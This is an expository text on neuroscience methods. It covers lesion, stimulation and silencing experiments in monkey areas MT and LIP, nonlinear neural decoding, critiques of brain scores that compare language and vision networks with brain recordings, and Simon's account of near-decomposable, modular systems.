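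MT therefore holds enough information for the task, but the monkey might still rely on some other area. To find out, the researchers injected a toxin into the part of MT that covers one region of the visual field. The next day, a monkey needed three to eight times as much coherence as before to judge motion there. The lesion did not affect its judgements of motion on the other side of the visual field, or its ability to see the orientation of stationary stripes. The monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey lost all of MT in one hemisphere and never fully recovered.

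The lesions show that the task depends on MT, but not that it depends on the direction signals there. MT might only supply a general boost that another area needs. Microstimulation can test whether the direction signals matter. On half of the trials, while the dots were on the screen, the researchers passed a weak current (10 microamps, 200 pulses a second) through an electrode among MT neurons that shared a preferred direction. The monkeys' judgements shifted towards that direction. A general boost would not favour one direction over the other, so the brain must treat activity in these neurons as evidence for their preferred direction, much as a linear decoder would.

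Suppressing the neurons should have the opposite effect. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues used a virus to give MT neurons a light-sensitive protein that let red laser light reduce their firing. They ran 23 sessions with two monkeys and turned the laser on in a random half of the trials. The laser cut the activity of a small cluster of neurons by a third on average. When it cut activity by more than 45 percent, the monkeys' choices shifted away from the neurons' preferred direction. The shift was equivalent to the effect of changing coherence by 2.1 percentage points.

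On some trials the monkeys could take a small but certain reward instead of answering, and they did so most often when the motion was weak. The laser shifted these choices in a similar way, by 2.9 points. This suggests that the same activity contributes to both the decision and the animal's confidence in it.

The effect did not last, however. In the longer sessions, choices shifted by 3.5 points over the first 500 trials but by only 0.7 after that, which was not significantly different from zero, even though the laser suppressed the neurons at least as strongly as before. Even within the first 500 trials, the shift was 4.7 points when the dots appeared briefly but 0.6 when they stayed on for longer than about 350 milliseconds. Long and short trials came in random order, and the laser suppressed early activity equally in both, so something must have made up for the suppression within a fraction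 of a second.

Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later areas detect something abnormal about the suppressed signals and rely on other sources instead. The monkeys probably did not learn from rewards to ignore the affected neurons, because they earned slightly more reward on laser trials. If the researchers had used only long trials, they would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that the monkeys did not use these neurons.

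### Silencing MT and LIP

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is involved in choosing where to look. Many LIP neurons respond when the monkey is about to look at a particular part of the visual field. If one of the two targets is there, the neuron's firing rate rises while the monkey watches dots moving towards that target, and rises faster when coherence is higher. We would expect this of a neuron that adds up evidence until there is enough for a decision.

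Katz, Yates and colleagues recorded from MT and LIP in two monkeys and then silenced each area (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, 2016). Their main task used a patch of small striped elements drifting in one of two directions, rather than dots.

They first measured how closely each neuron's activity was related to the monkey's choices when the motion was identical. Their measure, choice probability, is the chance that the neuron fires more on a random trial with one choice than on a random trial with the other. A value of 0.5 means the activity is unrelated to the choice, and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly.

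They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons by imitating an inhibitory neurotransmitter. Each dose was 40 to 80 micrograms, at the high end of what earlier studies had used, and silenced neurons within an estimated 2.5 millimetres. Electrodes beside the injection site confirmed the silencing in every session. To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers fitted the curve

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

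where P is the probability of choosing a given target and x is the strength of motion towards it. The slope β measures sensitivity to motion, and α measures bias towards one target.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity (β) | −68.5% | −3.7% (not significant) |

For example, if β is normally 3 and α is 0, the monkey is right 82 percent of the time at a motion strength of 0.5. Reducing β by 68.5 percent lowers this to 62 percent, while reducing β by 3.7 percent lowers it only to 81 percent. Silencing LIP did not significantly change the monkeys' bias either.

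The muscimol in LIP did affect other behaviour. When the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered locations, they chose the one on the affected side about 9 percent less often. In MT, the impairment disappeared when the stimulus was moved outside the affected part of the visual field.

A decoder trained to predict the monkey's choice would do better with LIP neurons than with MT neurons, yet MT was the area the monkeys needed for the task. MT's low choice probability is unsurprising if the decision pools many neurons, since each then contributes little. LIP's high choice probability could arise if LIP receives signals about a decision made elsewhere, as Katz and colleagues suggest. This is consistent with Weichwald and colleagues' rules, under which activity can predict a later response without causing it. Choice signals are also present in well over 100 regions of the mouse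 brain, so finding them in LIP is only weak evidence that the decision is made there.

### Did other areas compensate?

Evidence from stimulation suggests a larger role for LIP. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP neurons gave monkeys a small bias towards the corresponding target. The stimulation also changed their response times by about as much as a change in accumulated evidence should. Katz and colleagues reply that electrical stimulation can also activate areas connected to LIP, so the effect may not have come from LIP itself.

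Jeurissen and colleagues thought that other circuits might have taken over when Katz and colleagues silenced LIP. They mapped where LIP neurons keep firing while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced that region in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. The silenced volume was about 1.5 times as large as in the earlier study. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, a virus gave the neurons a receptor that inhibited them when the monkey received the drug clozapine. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two flashes came first.

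In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys were biased against the target on the affected side. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they at first chose correctly about 60 percent of the time when that target was the right answer and 80 to 100 percent of the time when the other target was. The bias then faded and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions.

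Recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. When two of the monkeys were offered treats on both sides at the end, they still preferred the one on the unaffected side, so the compensation was specific to the task they had been practising. Brain scans from another experiment suggest that it might come from several areas in both hemispheres. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reports that activity in these areas increased when monkeys with LIP silenced in one hemisphere did choose a target on the affected side.

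Fading alone does not explain why Katz and colleagues found no effect. They looked for an early bias that wore off within sessions and found none. In 13 sessions they also tested the monkeys while the drug was still being injected, and again found no effect. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough of LIP working to weaken the effect and speed up compensation. They also suggest that the conspicuous striped elements may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time. But when Katz and colleagues silenced MT, the influence of the motion fell roughly evenly throughout the presentation, which suggests that the monkeys had been using all of it. Silencing LIP did not impair performance with moving dots either, though Katz and colleagues tried this in only two experiments.

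The larger dispute is about what LIP contributes. Jeurissen and colleagues found a consistent bias, but the effects on sensitivity varied between monkeys. A bias could mean that LIP makes one side of space more attractive without weighing evidence about motion. Jeurissen and colleagues answer that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere also has the evidence for both choices, so silencing one side should mainly cause a bias. Katz and colleagues had tried to reduce compensation from the other hemisphere by placing both targets on the affected side, and found no clear impairment in six sessions, though compensation within the same hemisphere could also explain that result.

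LIP can therefore probably influence these decisions, but it remains unclear whether it normally accumulates the evidence for them. A theory that can explain any negative result by compensation is also hard to test unless it predicts how fast the compensation happens and where it comes from.

Interventions are more informative when a model predicts what should change. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports an experiment on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps start eye movements. The researchers silenced part of it on one side and fitted a model of evidence accumulation to the monkeys' choices and response times. In the model, the amount of evidence needed to choose the target on the affected side rose by 31.9 percent. This suggests that the superior colliculus helps detect when there is enough evidence, which is more specific than saying it is involved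 in the decision.

### When the brain needs a nonlinear readout

The dictum can also lead researchers to the opposite mistake, assuming that the brain has no use for information that a linear decoder misses. In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) show how easily such information arises. Their first example is a model neuron that responds to edges of a certain orientation. Its response is positive when the edge is light on the left and dark on the right, and negative when light and dark are swapped.

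Suppose the response is +4 or −4 to a vertical edge and +1 or −1 to a tilted one. If both versions of each edge are equally common, the average response is zero for either orientation, so no weighted sum of such neurons can separate the two, as with the objects in the toy retina. But the squared response is 16 for a vertical edge and 1 for a tilted one, so squaring recovers the orientation completely.

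A nuisance variable affects the response but is irrelevant to the task. Here, it is which side of the edge is light. In other tasks, it can be an object's position or the lighting on a coloured surface. Many experiments hold such variables fixed, which can make a code look more linear than it would in ordinary life. If every edge were light on the left, a linear decoder would easily read edge orientation from this neuron's response.

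Yang and colleagues also propose a way to test whether an animal uses nonlinear information efficiently. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be any statistics of the neural responses, such as squares or products, and let the animal's estimate of the stimulus be a weighted sum of them. For each statistic, the discriminability d′ₖ is the difference between its averages for two stimuli, divided by the standard deviation of its noise. Let d′ be the discriminability of the animal's own estimates. If the weights are the best possible, then

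Cₖ = d′ₖ / d′

where Cₖ is the correlation between statistic k and the animal's estimate when the stimulus stays the same.

To see why, let F be the list of changes in the average statistics between the two stimuli, and let Γ be the statistics' noise covariance matrix. The best weights are proportional to Γ⁻¹F. The covariances of the statistics with the estimate are Γ times the weights, which is proportional to ΓΓ⁻¹F = F. So each statistic's covariance with the estimate is proportional to how much its average changes between the stimuli, and dividing by the standard deviations gives the formula.

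Suppose two statistics, R₁ and R₂, have independent noise of variance 1 and discriminabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. The best estimate is 0.6R₁ + 0.8R₂, which has a discriminability of 1. If the animal used it, its estimate should have correlations of 0.6 with R₁ and 0.8 with R₂. If the animal weighted the two equally, its discriminability would be 0.99, but both correlations would be 0.71. The correlations can therefore distinguish two strategies that perform almost equally well.

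The researchers applied the test to recordings from V1 in two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw a striped pattern whose orientation came from either a narrow or a wide range around the same average, and had to indicate which range it came from. A pattern tilted far from the average in either direction probably came from the wide range. The answer therefore depends on the squared deviation from the average, which suits a quadratic readout of neurons tuned to orientation.

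Squares and products of the V1 responses carried information about the correct answer and correlated with the monkeys' choices roughly as the formula predicts. The slope between measured and predicted correlations was 0.96 for one monkey and 0.75 for the other, where 1 is optimal. For products of two neurons' responses, the measured and predicted values correlated at 0.72 and 0.53. These correlations fell to 0.11 and 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the data so that the two responses came from trials with different orientations. The nonlinear information therefore came from variation in the stimulus, not from noise inside the brain.

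This is good evidence that the monkeys' choices depended on information that a linear readout of V1 would miss, but it does not show that later areas read these neurons. When many neurons carry the same information, a neuron can correlate with the choice in the predicted way even if the brain reads only the others. Yang and colleagues also warn that feedback from later areas can make an inefficient readout look efficient. They expect the method to work for moderately complex tasks, but not for recognising objects in natural images, where the necessary nonlinear functions are too complicated to list.

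### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Even a clear effect of an intervention can be misleading. Jeurissen and colleagues cite work showing that suddenly silencing one brain area can disrupt others that normally depend on it. Behaviour may then be impaired even though the silenced area does not perform the function being tested.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried this and other methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked which games would still start.

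Removing a transistor could stop every game, none of them, or only one, depending on the transistor. Each transistor belongs to a circuit for some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and none is specific to a game. But a researcher who found a neuron whose removal stopped only one behaviour might say that it was specialised for that behaviour, which here would mean that the chip contained Donkey Kong transistors.

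Suppose only Donkey Kong uses a certain operation when it starts. Removing a transistor needed for that operation would stop Donkey Kong but leave the other two games running. If the researchers added a fourth game that used the same operation, the transistor would no longer look specialised for Donkey Kong.

The simulation had no measurement noise and the chip could not compensate for damage, so better data would not have prevented the mistake. Researchers could make the same mistake with artificial networks, where they can remove any unit just as precisely. Removing a transistor showed only that a game no longer started. The MT experiments are more convincing because the researchers predicted from the neurons' tuning which way the monkeys' choices would shift, and stimulation and suppression shifted them in opposite directions.

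## What does it mean when an artificial network predicts brain activity?

An encoding model needs a description of the stimulus, and since about 2014 researchers have often taken that description from an artificial network. They show the same pictures or sentences to a subject and to a network, then test how well a weighted sum of the network's activations predicts the activity of each neuron or voxel. The best networks predict so well that some researchers have concluded that brains and networks process pictures and language in similar ways. If that were right, researchers could study a network in place of the brain, because they can inspect every part of a network, as Jonas and Kording could with their microprocessor.

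### How to compute a brain score

In a study of reading, the procedure goes as follows:

1. A person reads a few hundred sentences in a scanner, and the researcher records each voxel's response to each sentence.
2. The researcher runs the same sentences through a trained language model and records the activations of one layer. The model produces a list of activations for every word, so the researcher either keeps the list for the last word of the sentence or adds up the lists for all its words.
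3. Using some of the sentences, the researcher fits a ridge regression that predicts each voxel's response from the activations.
4. The researcher correlates the regression's predictions for the held-out sentences with the recorded responses, and divides by the noise ceiling.
5. The researcher repeats this for every layer, averages over voxels and people, and usually reports the best layer.

Many researchers call the result a brain score. The brain data determine only the regression weights in step 3, because the network learned its own weights from text.

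Two studies can report different scores for equally good predictions. Suppose the predictions for a voxel correlate at 0.24 with its responses, and the ceiling is a correlation of 0.32. The score is 0.24/0.32 = 0.75. Researchers who report explained variance square both correlations before dividing, and get 0.56. When the ceiling is low, even a high score can account for little of the variance in the recordings. With a ceiling of 0.32, a perfect score accounts for only about 10 percent of it.

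### Object recognition

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues tested almost 6,000 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They compared the networks with the responses of 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT) to 5,760 images of objects. The networks had random filter weights and differed in 57 settings, such as the thresholds of the units and the number of layers, which was at most three. For each network, the researchers measured how accurately a linear decoder of its output could categorise the objects, and how much of the variance in IT responses a weighted sum of its output could predict on new images.

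Networks that were better at categorising also predicted IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings, and 0.78 among networks from an automatic search for settings that improved categorisation. That search used no neural data, yet its best networks predicted IT as well as networks from a search for settings that improved IT prediction itself.

The researchers then built a larger network with four layers, which they chose for its performance on a separate set of objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its middle layers predicted V4 well. A hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of the categories predicted IT less well than the network, so the network's success did not come only from telling the categories apart. Yamins and colleagues concluded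 that the need to recognise objects shaped the visual cortex, and that optimising a suitable network for the same task produces similar responses in the network.

### Language

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues applied the method to 43 language models and three sets of recordings: fMRI scans of people reading short passages, recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain as people read single sentences, and fMRI scans of people listening to stories. The best predictor was GPT2-XL, a 2019 network trained to predict the next word of a text and tiny by today's standards. It scored close to 100 percent of the noise ceiling for the passages and the sentences, and 32 percent for the stories.

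Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, was unrelated to the scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes instead that the better predictors score higher because, in learning to predict words, they learn features of language that are useful for many purposes. The brain might use the same features without predicting anything.

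The study also tested the networks before training, when their weights were still random. Untrained GPT2-XL reached about 51 percent of the ceiling on average. To check whether the number of features alone could explain this, the researchers instead gave each word its own list of random numbers, as long as GPT2-XL's list of features. These lists scored below 15 percent. The researchers suggested that the transformer architecture itself captures something about how the brain processes language.

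### What sentence length and position can predict

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same three sets of recordings and found much simpler explanations for most of the scores.

They began by examining how the earlier study had divided its data. It had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as training sentences. Responses to neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean, so this is the kind of split Holdgraf and colleagues had advised against.

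To measure the effect of random train-test splits, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about language. It has one feature for each sentence in the experiment. A sentence has a high value on its own feature, lower values on those of its neighbours in the passage, and zero on those of all other passages. If the second and fourth sentences of a passage are in the training set and the third is in the test set, the model's prediction for the third will resemble the brain responses to the other two. With random splits, this model predicted the passage data better than GPT2-XL did, and accounted for 82 and 63 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments that make up the dataset. When whole passages are held out, the model can't predict the responses to them, because their features were zero throughout training.

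The choice of split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL best predicted brain activity. The early and late layers did best with random splits, while the middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split were negatively correlated, at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

When whole passages were held out, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage accounted for 98 percent of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 100 percent in the other. The network's architecture encodes both even without training. GPT-2 adds a fixed list of numbers to each word according to its position in the text, and these lists differ between positions before training begins. One of its nonlinear steps also makes the average activation positive, so the total over a sentence grows with the number of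 words. The earlier control with random lists could not detect these effects, because it used the same list for a word wherever the word appeared.

For the trained network, the researchers started with simple features and added more complex ones. The table shows the percentage of variance each set explained in held-out passages, without dividing by a noise ceiling.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
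|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15 | 3.71 |
| Sentence length and position | 1.34 | 3.14 |
| The above plus word meanings, ignoring context | 2.48 | 3.95 |
| The above plus word senses and sentence structure | 2.68 | 4.25 |
| The above plus GPT2-XL | 3.19 | 4.49 |

In the second experiment, length, position and a fixed list of numbers for each word predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. Adding GPT2-XL to all the simpler features still improved the prediction, by about a fifth in the first experiment and a twentieth in the second. The trained network therefore captures some information that the simpler features miss, but most of its score doesn't depend on that information.

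The results were no stronger in the other two datasets. In the electrode recordings, the position of a word in its sentence accounted for 82 percent of the variance that trained GPT2-XL explained. In the story data, GPT2-XL predicted no better than the average response when the researchers held out whole stories for testing.

However, position may predict a real part of language processing. The researchers who collected the electrode data thought that activity rose over the course of a sentence because the brain was building up the sentence's meaning. But any system that keeps track of position would predict this rise, so predicting it is still weak evidence that GPT2-XL builds up meaning in the same way.

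### How much of the language result survives

In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and Song extended the criticism to more models and datasets. Position and word rate fully accounted for the scores of untrained networks, and predicted brain activity about as well as trained networks did. Hadidi and colleagues also write that many studies in the field avoid these problems. A review of their work, published in *Open reviews* (2025), agrees that random splits are a mistake, but attributes the mistake to "a particular thread of papers".

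Supporters of the comparison have also run controls. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between language models and fMRI responses remain after reducing the number of dimensions and with new measures of similarity, and that they appear only for models trained on human language. This is evidence against the idea that any large set of numbers would predict brain activity. It is weaker evidence against the idea that simple features explain the correlations, because a model trained on human language may also represent individual words better, and those alone predict much of the response.

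*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) makes the strongest negative claim. It covers 414 comparisons between language models and brain recordings, most of them magnetic recordings of people listening to stories. No model in any comparison predicted the recordings better than both a baseline of simple timing and word features and the best of eight controls, such as random features with the same number of dimensions or the model's own features shifted in time.

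That result is less decisive than it looks. The model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, which suggests that the data or the processed features held too little signal to show whether language models resemble brains. The best of eight noisy control scores will also often be high by chance. Jia showed that the method could detect similarity between repeated recordings of a brain in one dataset, but a similar check between different people's recordings failed in another.

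Feghhi and colleagues note that their datasets are small and that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger in studies with more data from each person. The 2021 claim was that a language model explains nearly all of the explainable activity, but the data behind it support only the more modest claim that trained language models predict some activity that simple features miss.

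These criticisms don't directly apply to the 2014 work on vision. Yamins and colleagues tested their network on new images, placed objects on unrelated backgrounds, and compared the network with models based on pixels and simple edge filters, which did much worse.

### Do better networks still predict better?

Scores for vision have risen since 2014. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data*, the best layers of a network trained to classify objects had noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 with V4 and 0.88 with IT. Squaring these gives about 90 and 77 percent of the explainable variance, though these figures are not strictly comparable with the 48.5 percent from 2014 because the procedures differ.

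Networks that perform better on a task no longer reliably predict brain activity better. In language, the 2021 study had already reached the ceiling on two of three datasets by its own measure, so a better language model could not score noticeably higher on them. In vision, the correlation in the 2014 study came from comparing poor networks with good ones, and may be weaker among networks that are all good. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) cite a large comparison by Conwell and colleagues that found surprisingly little difference between network architectures in how closely they matched the brain.

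*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes language models deliberately trained to predict brain activity poorly while remaining good at modelling language. A network can therefore model language well without having activations that predict brain activity well. Ordinary training may still tend to produce both abilities, as the 2021 correlation suggested.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that networks also rank differently depending on the similarity measure. A high score on one kind of stimulus may not extend to another. In *Brittle Brain Encoding Poor Out of Distribution Generalization*, Harel (2025) recorded the brain activity of people playing a video game and found that encoding models predicted it poorly in contexts absent from their training data.

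### How flexible should the mapping be?

Every brain score depends on the mapping from the network's activations to brain activity. If that mapping is too flexible, it can do some of the processing itself, as a flexible decoder does with retinal activity. A powerful nonlinear regression could turn an early layer's activations into a late layer's, so both would predict IT equally well. Ivanova and colleagues therefore think that linear mappings often make sense for comparing sets of features, but they see no theoretical reason to require a linear mapping when the goal is to simulate a brain area as accurately as possible.

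Even a linear mapping can stretch some directions in activation space, shrink others, and ignore most of them. Representational similarity analysis, at the other extreme, fits no weights. It measures how different the activity patterns are for each pair of stimuli, in the brain and in the network, then checks whether the pairs that differ most in one also differ most in the other. With 100 pictures, there are 4,950 pairs to compare. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend an intermediate approach, such as fitting one weight for each layer or group of units. This allows some features to count for more in the brain than in the network, but does not let the mapping mix features freely.

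Layers with many independent directions have an advantage under a linear mapping, because more weighted sums of their activity are possible and some will track a voxel's responses. Testing on held-out data removes the benefit of fitting noise, but a large layer is still more likely to contain something that correlates with whatever drives the voxel. Ivanova and colleagues suggest reporting a mapping's complexity along with its accuracy. They discuss sample complexity as one measure, meaning the number of training examples a mapping needs to reach a given accuracy. Two layers that predict equally well when their mappings are trained on all the data may differ greatly when only a tenth of it is used.

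### Would the right model win?

Nobody knows the correct model of a brain area, so researchers cannot check directly whether brain scores favour it. They can run the test on simulated data, where they choose the correct model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with 20 vision networks and 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They fitted a linear mapping from each network to these judgements, then used each fitted network in turn to generate artificial judgements with a realistic amount of variability. They then fitted all 20 networks to each set of artificial judgements and checked which network predicted it best.

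The network that had generated the data scored highest less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of simulated trials. That is far above the 5 percent expected by chance, so the scores help identify the right network, but not reliably. The simulated data were judgements, not brain recordings. Comparisons using brain recordings are harder because the datasets are much smaller and the correct model is almost certainly not among the candidates.

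The earlier simulation with numbers written in binary and decimal showed that a wrong model can predict better than chance. This simulation shows that a wrong model can also predict best among the models compared.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* looks beyond prediction scores and compares patterns of similarity between brain regions. Each region of the visual cortex resembles some regions more than others, and these patterns are very similar from person to person. A network layer that matched one region should resemble the other regions as much as that region does. Highly ranked networks often fail this test, and networks with almost identical scores for a single region can differ sharply on it. The study concludes that a model can predict responses well enough to be a useful tool without being a good account of how the visual cortex computes them.

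Many researchers also regard the order of the layers as evidence, since early layers best predict early visual areas and later layers best predict later ones. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on fMRI responses from V1 to V4. A single-branch network that predicted all four areas jointly learned hierarchical representations, but a multi-branch network that predicted each area separately did not. A network can therefore predict these areas without computing each area's features from those of the previous area, and the match between layers and areas may partly reflect how networks learn to classify objects.

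*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that vision researchers could compare a network's layers against the already known order of the visual areas. Researchers know much less about the stages of language processing in the brain, so they can't make the same kind of comparison for language and have no agreed standard for a successful match.

### Easy features take up more of the variance

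All these scores rest on the assumption that whatever accounts for the most variance in a brain area matters most to what the area does. Lampinen and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in a small network they trained to report two properties of its input. One was easy, meaning that a weighted sum of the inputs could compute it, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly and generalised to new inputs. Both properties had the same role in its last hidden layer, since a linear readout turned each into an answer. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50 percent of that layer's variance and the nonlinear one for about 5 percent.

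Suppose a brain area's explainable variance divides in the same way, with 50 percent due to an easy feature, 5 percent to a hard one and the rest to other things. A network that computes only the easy feature could score 0.50, one that computes only the hard feature would score 0.05, and one that computes both could score 0.55. If the animal depends equally on both features, these scores are a poor measure of how much of the relevant computation each network shares with the animal.

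Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned earlier account for more of the variance. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

The rest comes largely from the fact that there may be several ways to compute a nonlinear feature. Take XOR, with blue or green squares and diamonds. One network might have a unit that responds only to blue diamonds and a unit that responds only to green squares, and add them. Another might have a unit that responds to anything blue or square and a unit that responds only to blue squares, and subtract the second from the first. Both give the right answer every time:

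| Stimulus | Network A: units | A: sum | Network B: units | B: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Green square | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Green diamond | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B compute the same thing, but A responds identically to blue squares and green diamonds, while B responds identically to blue diamonds and green squares. If the four stimuli are equally common, the best weighted sum of one network's units explains only a third of the variance in each unit of the other.

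Comparisons between networks can therefore be misleading. In one experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained only on easier tasks with the same inputs. A researcher who used similarity to choose the best model of a hard-task network would have chosen a network that could not do the hard tasks.

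The noise ceiling has a related problem, because researchers often estimate it by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's. If two people compute the same hard feature in different ways, neither person's activity will predict that part of the other's, and it will be counted as noise. A network could then reach the ceiling without computing the feature.

### What brains and networks have in common

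Researchers disagree about why networks and brains resemble each other. One explanation is the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Harel summarises as the view that the statistical structure of the world shapes internal representations, so that different systems converge whatever their architecture. Lampinen and colleagues take seriously the possibility that systems converge mainly on the easiest features, which dominate the variance in all the systems. They also suggest there may be real limits on which solutions a system can compute efficiently or learn.

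A 2025 study by Tuckute and colleagues, cited by Lampinen and colleagues, found that people's brain responses to language share a few interesting dimensions, but that most of the variance that is reliable within one person lies outside them. A network that predicted only the shared dimensions would capture something real about human language processing, but it would miss most of what is consistent in any one person's brain responses.

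A single score doesn't show whether a network has found those dimensions or others. *Back to the Feature* examines which dimensions of a language model contribute to its predictions of recordings from people listening to a story. If the same few dimensions accounted for most of the predictive accuracy across different models and people, that would be better evidence of convergence than similar overall scores.

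An even stronger claim is that brains and networks share preferred axes, meaning that individual neurons and individual units respond to the same features. Brain scores based on ridge regression cannot test this because, as with the feature fallacy, rotating a layer's activation space leaves the predictions unchanged. Testing for shared axes requires a measure that pairs units with neurons, such as the "soft matching distance" of Khosla and Williams. Lampinen and colleagues warn that such measures may still favour easy features because they depend on correlations between units, which high-variance features dominate. Shared dimensions only suggest that a layer as a whole is worth examining, but shared axes would mean that its single units are too.

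### Linear readouts from models of mouse visual cortex

Some networks learn directly from brain activity. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, studied "digital twins" of mouse V1, networks trained to predict how its neurons respond to video. They built eight versions that differed only in the part that processes each frame, and trained all of them on recordings from three freely moving mice. They then fitted linear probes to the networks' activations to identify the orientation of stripes, detect a faint target, or tell which way a field of dots was moving. The networks had not been trained on any of these tasks.

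Versions that predicted the neurons better also tended to support more accurate probes. The correlation was 0.88 for detecting the target, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion. The motion correlation fell just short of statistical significance, and most versions were close to chance on the motion task. Better predictors also spread their activity over more dimensions, which brought them closer to mouse V1. These correlations are rough because they come from only eight versions from one family of networks, but they suggest that learning to predict neurons leads a network to represent some of the visual features that V1 neurons respond to.

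The exceptions matter more for inferring mechanism from prediction. Two of the versions had almost identical correlations with the neurons, 0.527 and 0.533, and detected the target equally well. Yet a linear probe identified the orientation of the stripes 78 percent of the time from one and 61 percent from the other (chance was 12.5 percent). A researcher who used a digital twin in place of a mouse to study how V1 represents orientation could reach different conclusions depending on which version they chose, and they couldn't use the prediction scores to decide between the two.

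## Why do evolved systems tend to be modular?

Two models of the mouse visual cortex predicted its neurons equally well but differed internally, so good prediction doesn't explain how a system works. Researchers usually explain a system by studying its parts, which is easier if the parts work mostly independently. Evolution seems to have produced many modular systems of this kind. Biologists disagree about why, and the reason matters to anyone who expects artificial networks to be modular in the same way.

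### Near-decomposability

In the classic account, *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts form groups that interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with one another. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after several hours the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

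Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their average temperatures in the long run. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures in the building will change.

To explain why modular systems are common, Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers often telephone, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, for a total of 111 small assembly jobs per watch.

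Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Adding a part then takes T = 1/0.99 attempts on average, and every failed attempt means rebuilding all the earlier parts. If Sₖ is the expected number of steps needed to assemble k parts, then

Sₖ = T(1 + Sₖ₋₁), which gives Sₖ = T(Tᵏ − 1)/(T − 1)

For Tempus, k is 1,000, so he needs about 2.3 million steps. For Hora, k is 10, so each job takes about 10.6 steps and the 111 jobs take about 1,174. Hora is therefore almost 2,000 times as fast. Simon's own figure was 4,000. The calculation here comes from Saltzer's *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (1996), which corrects a mistake in Simon's.

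Simon concludes that hierarchies of stable parts are common because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. The argument requires only that some intermediate forms are stable, not that evolution has foresight. But it assumes that existing pieces are put together, which fits the origin of molecules and cells better than the origin of organs in an animal that grows from a single cell.

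### Scoring a network

Simon's definition leaves open how weak the links between groups must be. The usual measure for networks is Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It compares the share of links that fall within groups with the share expected if the links were random. For a network with L links,

Q = sum over groups of [l/L − (d/2L)²]

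where l is the number of links inside a group and d is the number of link ends attached to its nodes. A network with L links has 2L ends, so d/2L is the group's share of them. If the ends were paired at random, the chance that both ends of a link fell in the group would be about the square of that share.

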